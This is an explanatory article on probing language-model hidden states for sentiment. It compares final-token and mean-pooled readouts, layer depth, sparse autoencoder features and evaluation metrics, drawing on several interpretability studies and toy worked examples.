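# Reading sentiment from language model activations: which token position and which feature basis work best

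## What does it mean to read sentiment from a language model's activations?

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative attitude, or which emotion it expresses. One way to do it with a large language model is to ask the model and use its written answer. Another is to read the sentiment from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing the text. A small classifier trained on these numbers, called a probe, can often recover the text's sentiment. Some researchers use probes because they want a sentiment classifier that adds little computation to a model they already run, while others want to learn what the model represents and where.

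Researchers can look for sentiment in many different activations. The open model Gaperon, examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token after each layer. A 200-token review therefore yields 6,400 vectors, or about 26 million numbers. Anyone building a probe has to choose a readout position (the token or tokens whose vectors the probe receives), a layer, and a feature basis (the coordinates that describe the vector).

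### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A language model first cuts the text into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates every token's vector in turn. The update is an addition. Leaving out a rescaling step, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes it as

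$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of the layer's attention step and $f_i^l$ the output of its feed-forward network. The hidden state is thus a running sum: the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Another name for it is the residual stream.

The two added terms do different jobs. The feed-forward network works on one token at a time. Attention moves information between tokens, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each attention head's output as a weighted sum over positions:

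$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^{l-1} W$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $W$ is a matrix the model learned in training. Layers exchange information only through the hidden states, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) stresses, so the hidden states are the natural thing to probe. Other activations, such as the outputs of single attention heads, can also be probed. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) chose the hidden state after it gave marginally higher accuracy in preliminary runs.

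The condition $j \le i$ in the sum means that the hidden state at token $i$ depends only on that token and earlier ones, so it can't reflect sentiment expressed later in the text. This is true at the start, because $h_i^0$ depends only on token $i$ and its position. If it is true after one layer, it is also true after the next, because attention at token $i$ uses only states up to $i$ and the feed-forward network uses only the state at token $i$. In the review "Slow but lovely." the hidden state of "Slow" is therefore the same whether the writer goes on to praise the film or to pan it.

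Only the last token's state has access to the whole text, which is why *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) probes that token. But the model uses this state to predict the next token, and that task doesn't ensure that the state will hold a clear record of how favourable the text was.

### The linear probe

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state:

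$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $w$ has one weight for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. A score above zero counts as positive sentiment, a score below zero as negative. To find $w$ and $b$, researchers usually use logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and looks for the weights that minimise the average of

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

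over the training texts, with $y = 1$ for a positive text and $y = 0$ for a negative one. In each step of gradient descent a text shifts $w$ in proportion to $(y-p)\,h$, so texts that the probe already classifies confidently and correctly hardly move it. The problem is convex, which means that training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Since a hidden state may have more entries than there are labelled texts, a penalty on large weights is common. The language model itself stays fixed throughout.

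*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probes misclassified 99% of validation images when applied to the input and 31% when applied after the last block of layers. The later layers cannot contain information about an image that its pixels lacked, but they put that information in a form that is easier to separate with a flat boundary. Likewise, a review's text already determines its sentiment as well as anything in the model can, and a linear probe measures how much of the sentiment information a weighted sum of activations can recover.

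The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) calls the projection of a hidden state onto such a direction its "sentiment activation". Logistic regression is one way to estimate the direction. A simpler way is to subtract the average hidden state of negative texts from that of positive texts.

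For a worked case, take "Slow but lovely." again, in a toy model with two layers and hidden states of three entries. The numbers are made up. The full stop starts as (0.1, 0.0, 0.2). In the first layer attention adds (0.3, −0.1, 0.0) and the feed-forward network adds (0.0, 0.2, 0.1), which gives (0.4, 0.1, 0.3). The second layer adds (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.2), and the final state is (1.0, 0.0, 0.2). With $w$ = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and $b$ = −0.6, the score is 2.0 − 0.0 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 1.5. The same probe gives these results at the four tokens:

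| Token | Hidden state after layer 2 | Score $s$ | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2) | −2.1 | 0.11 |
| but | (−0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| lovely | (1.3, −0.1, 0.4) | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| . | (1.0, 0.0, 0.2) | 1.5 | 0.82 |

Final-token reading calls the review positive with some confidence. Mean pooling, which averages the four states before scoring, gives 0.225, a probability of about 0.56. Nothing has changed except the readout position. (Whether the average does better or worse over thousands of real reviews is an empirical matter, and in practice one would train a separate probe for each way of reading.)

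### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe puts on the right side of zero. AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive text above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. Suppose three positive reviews score 1.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and three negative ones score 0.4, −0.3 and −1.1. Five of the six scores are on the right side of zero, so accuracy is 83%. The positive review scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one positive and one negative review, so AUROC is 0.89.

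If every score rises by 2, as might happen when the texts come from another website with a different house style, the order stays the same and AUROC is still 0.89. But all six reviews now count as positive, and accuracy drops to 50%. A probe can therefore rank texts as well as before while its threshold misclassifies many of them. Di Palma and colleagues report accuracy and Kantamneni and colleagues report AUROC, so one can't compare their figures directly.

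### Sparse autoencoders and their features

The individual entries of a hidden state are poor units for a person to interpret. One could rotate the whole space of hidden states, adjust the matrices that write to it and read from it to match, and get the same model with quite different entries. As expected, Tigges and colleagues found that their sentiment directions spread over many entries. Neurons are better candidates. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a value inside the feed-forward network just after its non-linear step, and because of that step, neurons can't be rotated freely without changing the model. Rotation makes no difference to a linear probe on the full hidden state, because the probe's weights can rotate too. The choice of basis starts to matter when someone restricts the probe to a few coordinates or wants to know what those coordinates represent.

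A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better coordinates. It is a small network that learns, without any labels, to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder produces the code $z$ and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from it:

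$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no entry of $z$ is ever negative. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes active features, which drives most entries of $z$ to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant, TopK, that drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Their dictionary for GPT-4 has 16 million features, and Kantamneni and colleagues used published SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and one million features for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

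Each feature is one slot in this dictionary, with an encoder row that determines when it becomes active and a decoder column that is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Its activation $z_j$ on a given token is a single number, usually zero. In the toy review, the full stop has state (1.0, 0.0, 0.2). If $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero and only two features are active, one with direction (1, 0, 0) at strength 0.9 and one with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) at strength 0.2, the reconstruction is (0.9, 0.12, 0.16). This is close to the original state, but the earlier probe would give it a score of 1.16 instead of 1.5. A probe that receives only SAE features cannot read any part of the sentiment that is in the reconstruction error.

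An SAE's feature activations can't go below zero, so it typically needs separate features for praise and complaint, whereas one direction in the raw space covers both. The features also come without names, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which each one is most active and writes a description, which may be wrong.

### Four meanings of "readable"

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that papers in this field often use words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without precise definitions. When someone claims that sentiment is readable from a certain place in a model, the claim could be any of these:

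- A probe does well on held-out texts, meaning texts from the same dataset that played no part in its training.
- A few features are enough. Sparse probing tests this by allowing the probe only $k$ neurons or SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, pick the $k$ features whose average activation differs most between the two classes, and then fit a logistic regression on those alone.
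- A person can interpret what the probe relies on.
- The probe keeps working on new data, such as product reviews after training on film reviews, or another language.

An option can do well on one of these and poorly on another. The clearest example comes from a task unrelated to sentiment, deciding whether a text contains the phrase "living room". Kantamneni and colleagues found a single SAE feature in Gemma-2-9B that did this with an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out English texts. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", fits the task. So the feature is accurate, it is only one feature, and anyone can understand it. But when the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They found that the feature detected the English words and wasn't active at all on the French phrase. A sentiment feature that responds to "superb" and "delightful" could easily fail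 in the same way.

Logistic regression on the full hidden state beat probes on SAE features when averaged over the 113 classification datasets in that study, and it often held up better when the test texts differed from the training texts. But it has thousands of weights, none of them named. A probe that uses only a few features is not necessarily easy to interpret either. One feature in the same study picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, yet its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

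None of the four meanings requires the model to use the information. One of Belinkov's central criticisms of probing is that the probe and the model are trained separately, and the probe may find information that plays no part in the model's predictions. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene on the activations. In ablation, for example, they remove a direction or feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes. High held-out accuracy doesn't establish that the probe has found sentiment either, because topic, length or single words may also predict the label.

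### The texts and their labels

Most of the evidence on sentiment probes comes from a handful of English datasets.

| Dataset | Texts | Typical length | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film-review excerpts | One sentence, about 20 words | Human annotators, who rated whole sentences and the phrases inside them |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Film-review excerpts | One sentence, about 20 words | The "fresh" or "rotten" verdict on the full review |
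| IMDb | Film reviews by site users | Often 200 words or more | The reviewer's own star rating |
| Yelp polarity | Reviews of local businesses | A paragraph or more | The reviewer's own star rating |
| Amazon polarity | Product reviews | A paragraph | The reviewer's own star rating |
| Emotion | Twitter messages | One sentence, about 20 words | Hashtags that the writers attached |

The first five datasets have two classes, positive and negative. The Emotion set has six (joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise), so a probe computes six scores per text and picks the highest. The chance level also differs, because about a third of the messages are labeled joy and a probe that always predicted joy would be right that often.

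The source of the labels limits what a high score can mean. The annotators of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, from which SST-2 derives, judged the text they were shown. Star ratings are noisier labels because each one applies to a whole review, including minor details such as parking, and hashtags are noisier than star ratings.

Text length matters when choosing the readout position, because the last token may be far from the opinion in a long review but not in a 20-word excerpt. Published results can understate this effect. Di Palma and colleagues cut IMDb from 50,000 reviews to 14,000 and filtered them by length, down to a maximum of 132 (the paper gives no unit) against 56 for SST-2, so their IMDb texts are shorter than the site's reviews tend to be. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes are also not independent of each other. Their sentences come from the same collection of Rotten Tomatoes excerpts,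 so a probe that transfers from one dataset to the other has been tested on hardly any new text.

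## At which tokens and layers does sentiment appear?

Sentiment enters the hidden states at the words that express it. Other tokens can carry it only if an attention head has copied it from an earlier token. Where to probe therefore depends on which tokens receive these copies and at which layers.

### From emotional words to later tokens

The starting vectors from the lookup table already separate positive from negative words to some extent. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), the published version of their 2023 paper. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups points without labels, to split the vectors of positive and negative adjectives into two groups. Before the first layer, these groups classified unseen adjectives with 100% accuracy and verbs such as "loved" and "despised" with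 83%. After the first layer, both figures were 100%. The test sets were tiny (these scores move in steps of one twelfth), so the exact values mean little. Accuracy on adverbs was at chance before the first layer and reached 84% at layer 6.

A word's vector also changes with its context. In "I don't like you", the sentiment activation at "like" starts out positive and turns negative in later layers, while at "fail" in "You never fail" it goes from negative to positive. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 such examples and found that the sign flipped between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of them, depending on how they estimated the sentiment direction. They also traced part of the mechanism in "I would not hesitate", where an attention head in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" back to "not". The same head doesn't attend to "always" in "I would always hesitate". In "Funny it was not", the negation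 comes after "Funny" and can't change the activation there, so the correction has to appear at a later token.

Copying to later tokens uses the same weighted sum. Suppose that a head's matrix $W$ passes the sentiment direction through unchanged and maps nothing else onto it. The head then adds to a token's sentiment activation the weighted average of the activations at that token and the ones before it. Take "Slow but lovely." with made-up sentiment activations of −2, 0, 3 and 0 for its four tokens. If the full stop attends to them with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, it receives

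$$0.1(-2) + 0.1(0) + 0.6(3) + 0.2(0) = 1.6$$

and now carries positive sentiment, although a full stop expresses none. With the weights on "Slow" and "lovely" exchanged, it would receive −0.9. What a later token holds therefore depends on where the model's heads attend, and the model learned those attention patterns to predict text, with no aim of producing a fair average of the opinions in a review.

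### Commas, full stops and names

Tigges and colleagues used toy reviews to test whether a model stores sentiment at the emotional words and retrieves it from there only when predicting the final word. In each review, the writer calls a movie something like "incredible", adds that they "enjoyed" it, and ends with "Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive or both negative, and the model should continue with a matching word, such as "great" or "terrible".

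The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on one version of a prompt and stored its activations. They then ran it on the version with the opposite sentiment, replaced chosen activations with the stored ones, and measured how far the output moved. They usually measured this with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the positive next words minus its score for the negative ones. A large shift means the replaced activations matter for the answer. Path patching, a finer variant, changes only what one component passes to another.

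In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found nine attention heads that do most of this task. Some attend directly from the last token to the adjective and the verb. Others, mainly two heads in layer 7, attend to those words from the second "movie" and write sentiment there. Heads in layers 8 and 9 then attend from the last token to that "movie". Path patching through the two layer-7 heads shifted the logit difference by only 7% and 4%, so this indirect route has only a small effect in a prompt this short.

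It matters much more in the second toy task, a story about two characters. Carl hates parties, but "Jack loves parties, and joins them whenever possible." Both are invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The model should give "excited" a higher probability than "nervous", and the smallest model that could do this was Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. At the second "Jack" and at "feels", the important heads attended mainly to the comma after "loves parties" and less to the words of the phrase. At the final "very", other heads, and some of the same ones, attended to "Jack" and "feels". So the sentiment passed from "loves" to the comma, then to "Jack" and the neutral verb "feels", and finally to "very", where the model produces the answer.

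To measure how much of the effect runs through punctuation, Tigges and colleagues worked with value vectors. A head's value vector at a token is the content it would copy from there, the product $hW$ in the attention formula. They froze the attention weights, so that the model couldn't simply attend elsewhere, and swapped value vectors between stories of opposite sentiment:

- Swapping them only in the phrases before the commas, with the punctuation frozen at its old values, lowered the logit difference by 38%.
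- Swapping them only at the commas and full stops lowered it by 37%.
- Swapping all of them lowered it by 75%.

Punctuation thus accounted for about half of the effect. The effect of commas is probably near its largest here, because all of these stories follow one template in which a comma comes right after the crucial phrase.

The model also relied more on the full stops as the researchers inserted more irrelevant text after each statement of preference, such as sentences about a red hat or a weekly walk around the lake. The effect of patching the full stops, divided by the effect of patching the phrases before them, was 0.29 with no inserted text, 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. This trend is interesting for reviews because the verdict may be hundreds of tokens from the end, but 22 tokens is only about one sentence, so the trend shouldn't be extrapolated very far.

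Tigges and colleagues call this pattern the "summarization motif" and compare it to the classification token in BERT, an older language model, which is reserved for a summary of the text. GPT-style models have no such token, and on this account they learn to use commas, full stops and some nouns instead. In GPT-style models, a token's hidden state can't depend on later tokens, so the sentiment stored at a comma in a review can't depend on a question that follows the review.

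### How much of the model's answer depends on commas?

To test real sentences rather than templates, the researchers used film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They appended "Review Sentiment:" to each sentence and had Pythia-2.8b choose between "positive" and "negative" without any examples or training. They kept only sentences that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy before any intervention was 100%.

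They then ablated the sentiment direction by replacing the hidden state's component along it with that component's average value, at every chosen token and in every layer. They had found the direction with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the direction that most changes the model's answer when the component along it is swapped between positive and negative toy reviews.

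| Ablated part of the hidden state | Tokens | Accuracy afterwards | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | – |
| Random directions | All | Above 99% | Less than 1% |
| Sentiment direction | All | 62% | −71% |
| Sentiment direction | Commas only | 82% | −18% |
| Entire hidden state | Commas only | 81% | −17% |

The 2023 version of the paper gives its main results, 76% and 36%, as shares of the 50 points between perfect accuracy and the 50% expected from random guessing. Ablating the sentiment direction everywhere lowers accuracy by 38 points, or 76% of that gap. Ablating it at commas lowers accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the gap. The commas therefore account for 47% of the total effect (18 of 38 points), not 36%.

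Removing random directions barely changed the score, so the drop in accuracy is unlikely to be just the result of damaging a model that started at 100% and could only get worse. In the last two rows of the table, removing everything specific to a comma lowered accuracy by 19 points, and removing only the sentiment direction lowered it by 18. Nearly all of what the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along that one direction.

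The 47% still doesn't measure how much sentiment information is stored at commas. If a later word holds the same information as a comma, the model can use that copy when the comma's is ablated, so ablation understates what the comma stored. The figure also applies only to sentences that have commas and that a fairly weak model gets right.

There is less evidence for longer texts. Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction at every token of 2,000 IMDb reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, and accuracy fell from 100% to 57%. The direction therefore matters in texts of several sentences too. But because they ablated it at every token, the result doesn't show how much sentiment information passes through punctuation.

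These results are from 2023, on models that were small even then. The 2024 version reports that the findings replicate on models from three more families, Gemma, Qwen and StableLM. The models it names have 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the replication doesn't show whether models with 10 billion or more rely on commas to the same degree. The paper's suggestion that the pattern becomes more important as models handle longer contexts is still a guess.

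### The last tokens of a prompt about emotions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied the end of the text in ten newer instruction-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 6,800 short descriptions of events by people who also reported what they had felt, such as "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" (pride). The prompt asked for the emotion, gave two solved examples and ended in "Answer:". The model had to choose one of 13 labels, including "neutral".

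The task is hard even for people, who agree with the writers' own labels only about half the time. The models reached accuracies of roughly 40% or more. The researchers kept the examples that each model got right, at least 2,700 per model, and trained linear probes on the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The results therefore describe how models arrive at correct answers, and a probe's accuracy on this filtered set would overestimate its accuracy on the full dataset.

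In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the linear probe's accuracy rose until layer 10 and then stayed about level. In the other nine models, accuracy also levelled off around the middle layers. A small non-linear probe did considerably better than the linear one in the early layers, so those layers contained some sentiment information that the linear probe couldn't recover. The non-linear probe's accuracy also peaked around layer 10.

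Interventions point to the same depth. Tak and colleagues copied last-token hidden states from one example into another with a different emotion. In the early layers this had no effect on the answer, but from about layer 10 onwards it usually changed the answer to the first example's emotion. Copying only the attention outputs transferred the emotion in layers 9 to 11, and copying the feed-forward outputs did so in slightly later layers. Layer 9 is also the first layer at which the last token attends mostly to emotionally important words in the description, while earlier layers attend mostly to syntax. Past layer 10, removing a whole layer's attention output at all tokens had little effect on the answer. A control task with a similar prompt, naming the first word of the text, depended on attention in the final layers instead, so not every prompt gets its answer in the middle layers.

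The researchers also probed each of the last five tokens separately, again in Llama 3.2 1B, from the end of the event description to the closing "Answer:". The emotion signal rose steadily from the first of these tokens to the last. The researchers had suspected that the last token of the description might be special, as the end of a phrase is in some earlier work on factual recall, but they found no clear sign of that.

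This result and the findings on punctuation could both be right, although the punctuation findings suggest there should be a summary at the end of the description. Tigges and colleagues swapped or ablated all commas or full stops at once and through all layers, whereas Tak and colleagues mostly intervened on one token at a time and over one to five layers, which would leave intact any information that several tokens share. The tasks also differ, because choosing among 13 emotions for a described event takes more inference than detecting that a sentence is favourable. The last token of a prompt that asks for an emotion therefore seems a good place to read it, but Tak and colleagues' experiment gives little evidence about which tokens inside a plain review hold its sentiment.

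### How the signal changes with depth

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how well sentiment can be read at different depths in three newer instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They gave each model the first 120 words of each of 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, with no question attached. They estimated directions from the last-token states of 1,000 reviews and tested them on the other 1,000. At each of ten depths, they report the AUROC of the best of six candidate directions.

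| Depth (share of layers) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.831 |
| 0.25 | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.922 |
| 0.3125 | 0.971 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| 0.375 | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.975 |
| 0.4375 | 0.980 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.967 | 0.977 |
| 0.5625 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.977 |
| 0.625 | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.972 |
| 0.75 | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
| 0.875 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.967 |

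The early rise is large, with the share of review pairs that the probe misorders in Gemma dropping from 17% at one eighth of the depth to about 2% near the middle. The later decline is small, at most 0.017 in any of the three models. The 95% intervals extend about 0.01 on each side of the best values, which is too wide to distinguish neighbouring middle layers. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction at each depth using the same reviews on which they report results, which slightly inflates every layer's score. However, choosing on one half of the held-out reviews and testing on the other barely changed the results.

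The same study found a similar curve for telling true answers from false ones, with a rise to a peak at a depth of 0.44 to 0.5 and then a mild decline. So the shape of the curve probably reflects how these models build up and then use information at the last token, whatever the information is about.

Sentiment can also be readable at a depth where adding a sentiment direction has little effect on the answer. In the same sweep, Sadeghi and Becker followed the start of a review with "Overall, the experience was", added the mean-difference direction to the last token's state, and measured the change in the log-odds of positive over negative next words. At one eighth of the depth, the change was only 0.07 in Llama, 0.04 in Qwen and 0.002 in Gemma, although sentiment was already readable there with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92. At 0.44 of the depth, the change was 0.85, 0.59 and 0.73, respectively.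 Within each model, the added vector had the same strength relative to the size of the hidden state at every depth, but its side effects on unrelated text varied. Similarly, Tak and colleagues found that adding emotion directions to Llama 3.2 1B was ineffective in the early layers and much more successful after layer 9. They attribute this to later layers overwriting an early change.

Di Palma and colleagues had earlier tested all layers of three Llama models with twelve types of classifier. For positive versus negative sentiment, the best last-token probes reached roughly 90% accuracy in the middle layers at every model size. For the six emotions in the Twitter data, last-token accuracy was about 70% and peaked in what they call the initial layers. The best layers from their summary of results follow. "Pooled" means the best probe that combined the states of all tokens, and two numbers mean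 a tie.

| Model | Reading | SST-2 | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | Last token | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| | Pooled | 10 | 8 | 8 | 1 and 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | Last token | 13 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| | Pooled | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Last token | 14 | 11 | 14 | 4 |
| | Pooled | 3 | 4 | 9 and 14 | 0 |

In the last-token rows, the best layer for polarity lies between a third and half of the way up, which agrees well with Sadeghi and Becker. The claim that emotions are most detectable in the earliest layers holds for the two larger models but is less clear in the 1B model. There, the best last-token layer for emotions is 7 of 16, almost the same as for polarity, and with pooling, layer 10 does exactly as well as layer 1.

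One shouldn't read much into a single best layer either. With pooled states from the 8B model, the probe scores 96.05% on SST-2 at layer 3 and 95.99% at layer 14, a difference of one sentence out of 1,821. The researchers compared many combinations of layer, classifier and pooling by their test accuracy, so which one scored highest is partly luck. When the scores are this close, an early layer has a practical advantage because one can discard all the layers above it. The emotion classifier that Di Palma and colleagues built from the 8B model keeps only 743 million parameters, about 9% of the original.

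Tak and colleagues find emotions in the middle of the model, while Di Palma and colleagues find them near the bottom. The two studies used very different texts, and their prompts differed too. "A housemate came at me with a knife" names no emotion, so the model has to infer fear from the whole situation, whereas a tweet with a hashtag label may well contain a word that indicates the emotion. So emotion has no fixed depth in these models, and the best depth for a probe probably depends on how much the model has to combine words to get the answer.

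### What this predicts for final-token and pooled reading

If attention has to copy sentiment to the last token, reading sentiment from that token should work poorly in the earliest layers and best around the middle layers, once the copying is mostly complete. The depth curves fit this prediction. They also show that copying starts early, since even the lowest AUROC in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep is far above chance.

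Pooling over all tokens should make accuracy depend less on depth, because the pool includes the emotional words themselves and doesn't need attention to carry their sentiment to another token. The strong pooled results at layers 3 to 5 in the two larger Llama models fit this expectation, though the 1B model shows no such shift to early layers for polarity. An early pooled probe should make more mistakes on negated sentences than one from the middle layers, because in the lowest layers "like" in "don't like" still looks positive. An average score over a whole test set can hide these mistakes, because most reviews contain enough plain praise or complaint to be easy to classify.

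The punctuation results suggest a weakness of final-token reading in long reviews. If a full stop mainly holds the sentiment of its own sentence, then a review that ends in "I watched it on a Tuesday." ends on a neutral sentence, and the verdict has to come from earlier in the review. Final-token reading can work without a closing full stop, though. Sadeghi and Becker cut reviews off after 120 words, which in longer reviews will often be mid-sentence, and still got AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 at layers near the middle of all three models.

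Mean pooling has the opposite problem. Because a linear probe's score for an average of $T$ states is the average of its scores for each state,

$$w \cdot \bar h + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w \cdot h_t + b),$$

a comma that summarises a whole clause counts exactly as much as the word "the". In a 200-token review each contributes half a percent of the result. Averaging is therefore safe when most sentences lean the same way, and riskier when a reviewer spends nine sentences on the plot and one on the verdict. Averaging only the commas and full stops would keep the summaries and drop most of the neutral words, and comparing that with an equally large random set of tokens would be a direct test of whether punctuation is as useful to a probe as it is to the model.

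## Is the final token or an average over tokens the better place to read?

For single-sentence reviews, the choice makes little measurable difference. For longer reviews, averaging over all tokens did better in most available comparisons, by three to four percentage points of accuracy in the clearest one. But in one benchmark, the final token did much better for Llama-3.1-8B on long film reviews, so neither method is a safe default for an untested model.

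### How to turn many states into one vector

Suppose a text has $T$ tokens with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ at some layer, and each state has $d$ entries. A readout turns them into one vector $v$, which goes to the probe. The simplest readouts are

$$\text{final: } v = h_T, \qquad \text{mean: } v = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad \text{max: } v_j = \max_t h_{t,j}$$

Max pooling works entry by entry, so the first entry of $v$ may come from one token and the second from another. Min pooling does the same with the smallest values. Joining the mean, maximum and minimum end to end gives a vector of $3d$ entries. For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on this vector has 12,288 weights, compared with 4,096 for any of the simple readouts.

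Rotating the coordinates can change the result of max pooling, but it affects a linear probe on the mean no more than one on a single state. For example, two tokens with states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the maximum (1, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, the states are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their maximum is (0.71, 0.71), which is the first token's state, so the second token adds nothing. The coordinates of a hidden state are largely arbitrary, so there is no strong reason to expect an entry-by-entry maximum to keep the right information.

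One can pool the states and score the result, or score every token and pool the scores. Both methods give the same result for the mean, but not for the maximum. In the toy review "Slow but lovely." the four tokens scored −2.1, −0.8, 2.3 and 1.5, so the maximum score is 2.3. The entry-by-entry maximum of the four states is (1.3, 0.4, 0.4), which the same probe scores as 1.8.

The maximum score over tokens can be used to detect whether any token looks positive, which is useful for finding a single mention of a topic in a long document. It is less useful for polarity, because mixed text such as "Lovely but slow." also contains a token that looks positive. Judging polarity would require at least the minimum score as well.

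### Learned attention

Mean pooling fixes the weight of every token at $1/T$. An attention probe learns the weights instead, using an extra vector $q$ with $d$ entries:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} \exp(q \cdot h_i)}, \qquad v = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad s = w \cdot v + b$$

Training adjusts $q$, $w$ and $b$ together. If $q$ is zero, every token gets equal weight and the result is mean pooling. If $q$ is very long, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest $q \cdot h_t$. An attention probe can therefore learn to average all the tokens, to read almost only one, or to do something in between.

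In the toy review, $q$ = (2, 0, 0) gives the four tokens weights of 0.01, 0.04, 0.61 and 0.34, and the score rises from 0.225 with mean pooling to 1.86. But this $q$ is a bad choice because it weights tokens by the entry that carries most of the sentiment, so it would give high weights to praise and low weights to complaints. A good $q$ has to respond to opinions of either sign, and only experiments can show whether the hidden states contain such a direction. Attention probes also make the training problem non-convex, and their extra weights make overfitting easier when labelled texts are scarce.

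None of the comparisons in this section includes a learned $q$, although two of them include a method with "attention" in its name. In one, Di Palma and colleagues average the entries of each hidden state and pass these averages through the same exponential formula, with nothing to train. It isn't obvious why a token with a larger average entry should matter more. The method performs almost the same as the mean. With Llama 3.2 1B, both reach 94.50% on SST-2, and on IMDb they reach 93.96% and 94.00%. This is probably because positive and negative entries mostly cancel, so all tokens get nearly the same weight. The other method takes its weights from the language model's own attention, which the model learned for predicting text.

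### When averaging should help

A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose the probe's score at each token is a signal that has the sign of the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the noise at different tokens is independent. Averaging $n$ tokens then reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{average signal}}{1/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

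where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For a review of 100 tokens, this gives:

| Where the sentiment is | Final token | Mean of all 100 tokens | Mean of only the tokens with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal of 2.0 at 4 tokens, not including the last | 50% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| Signal of 0.3 at 50 tokens, including the last | 62% | 93% | 98% |
| Signal of 1.5 at the last token only | 93% | 56% | 93% |

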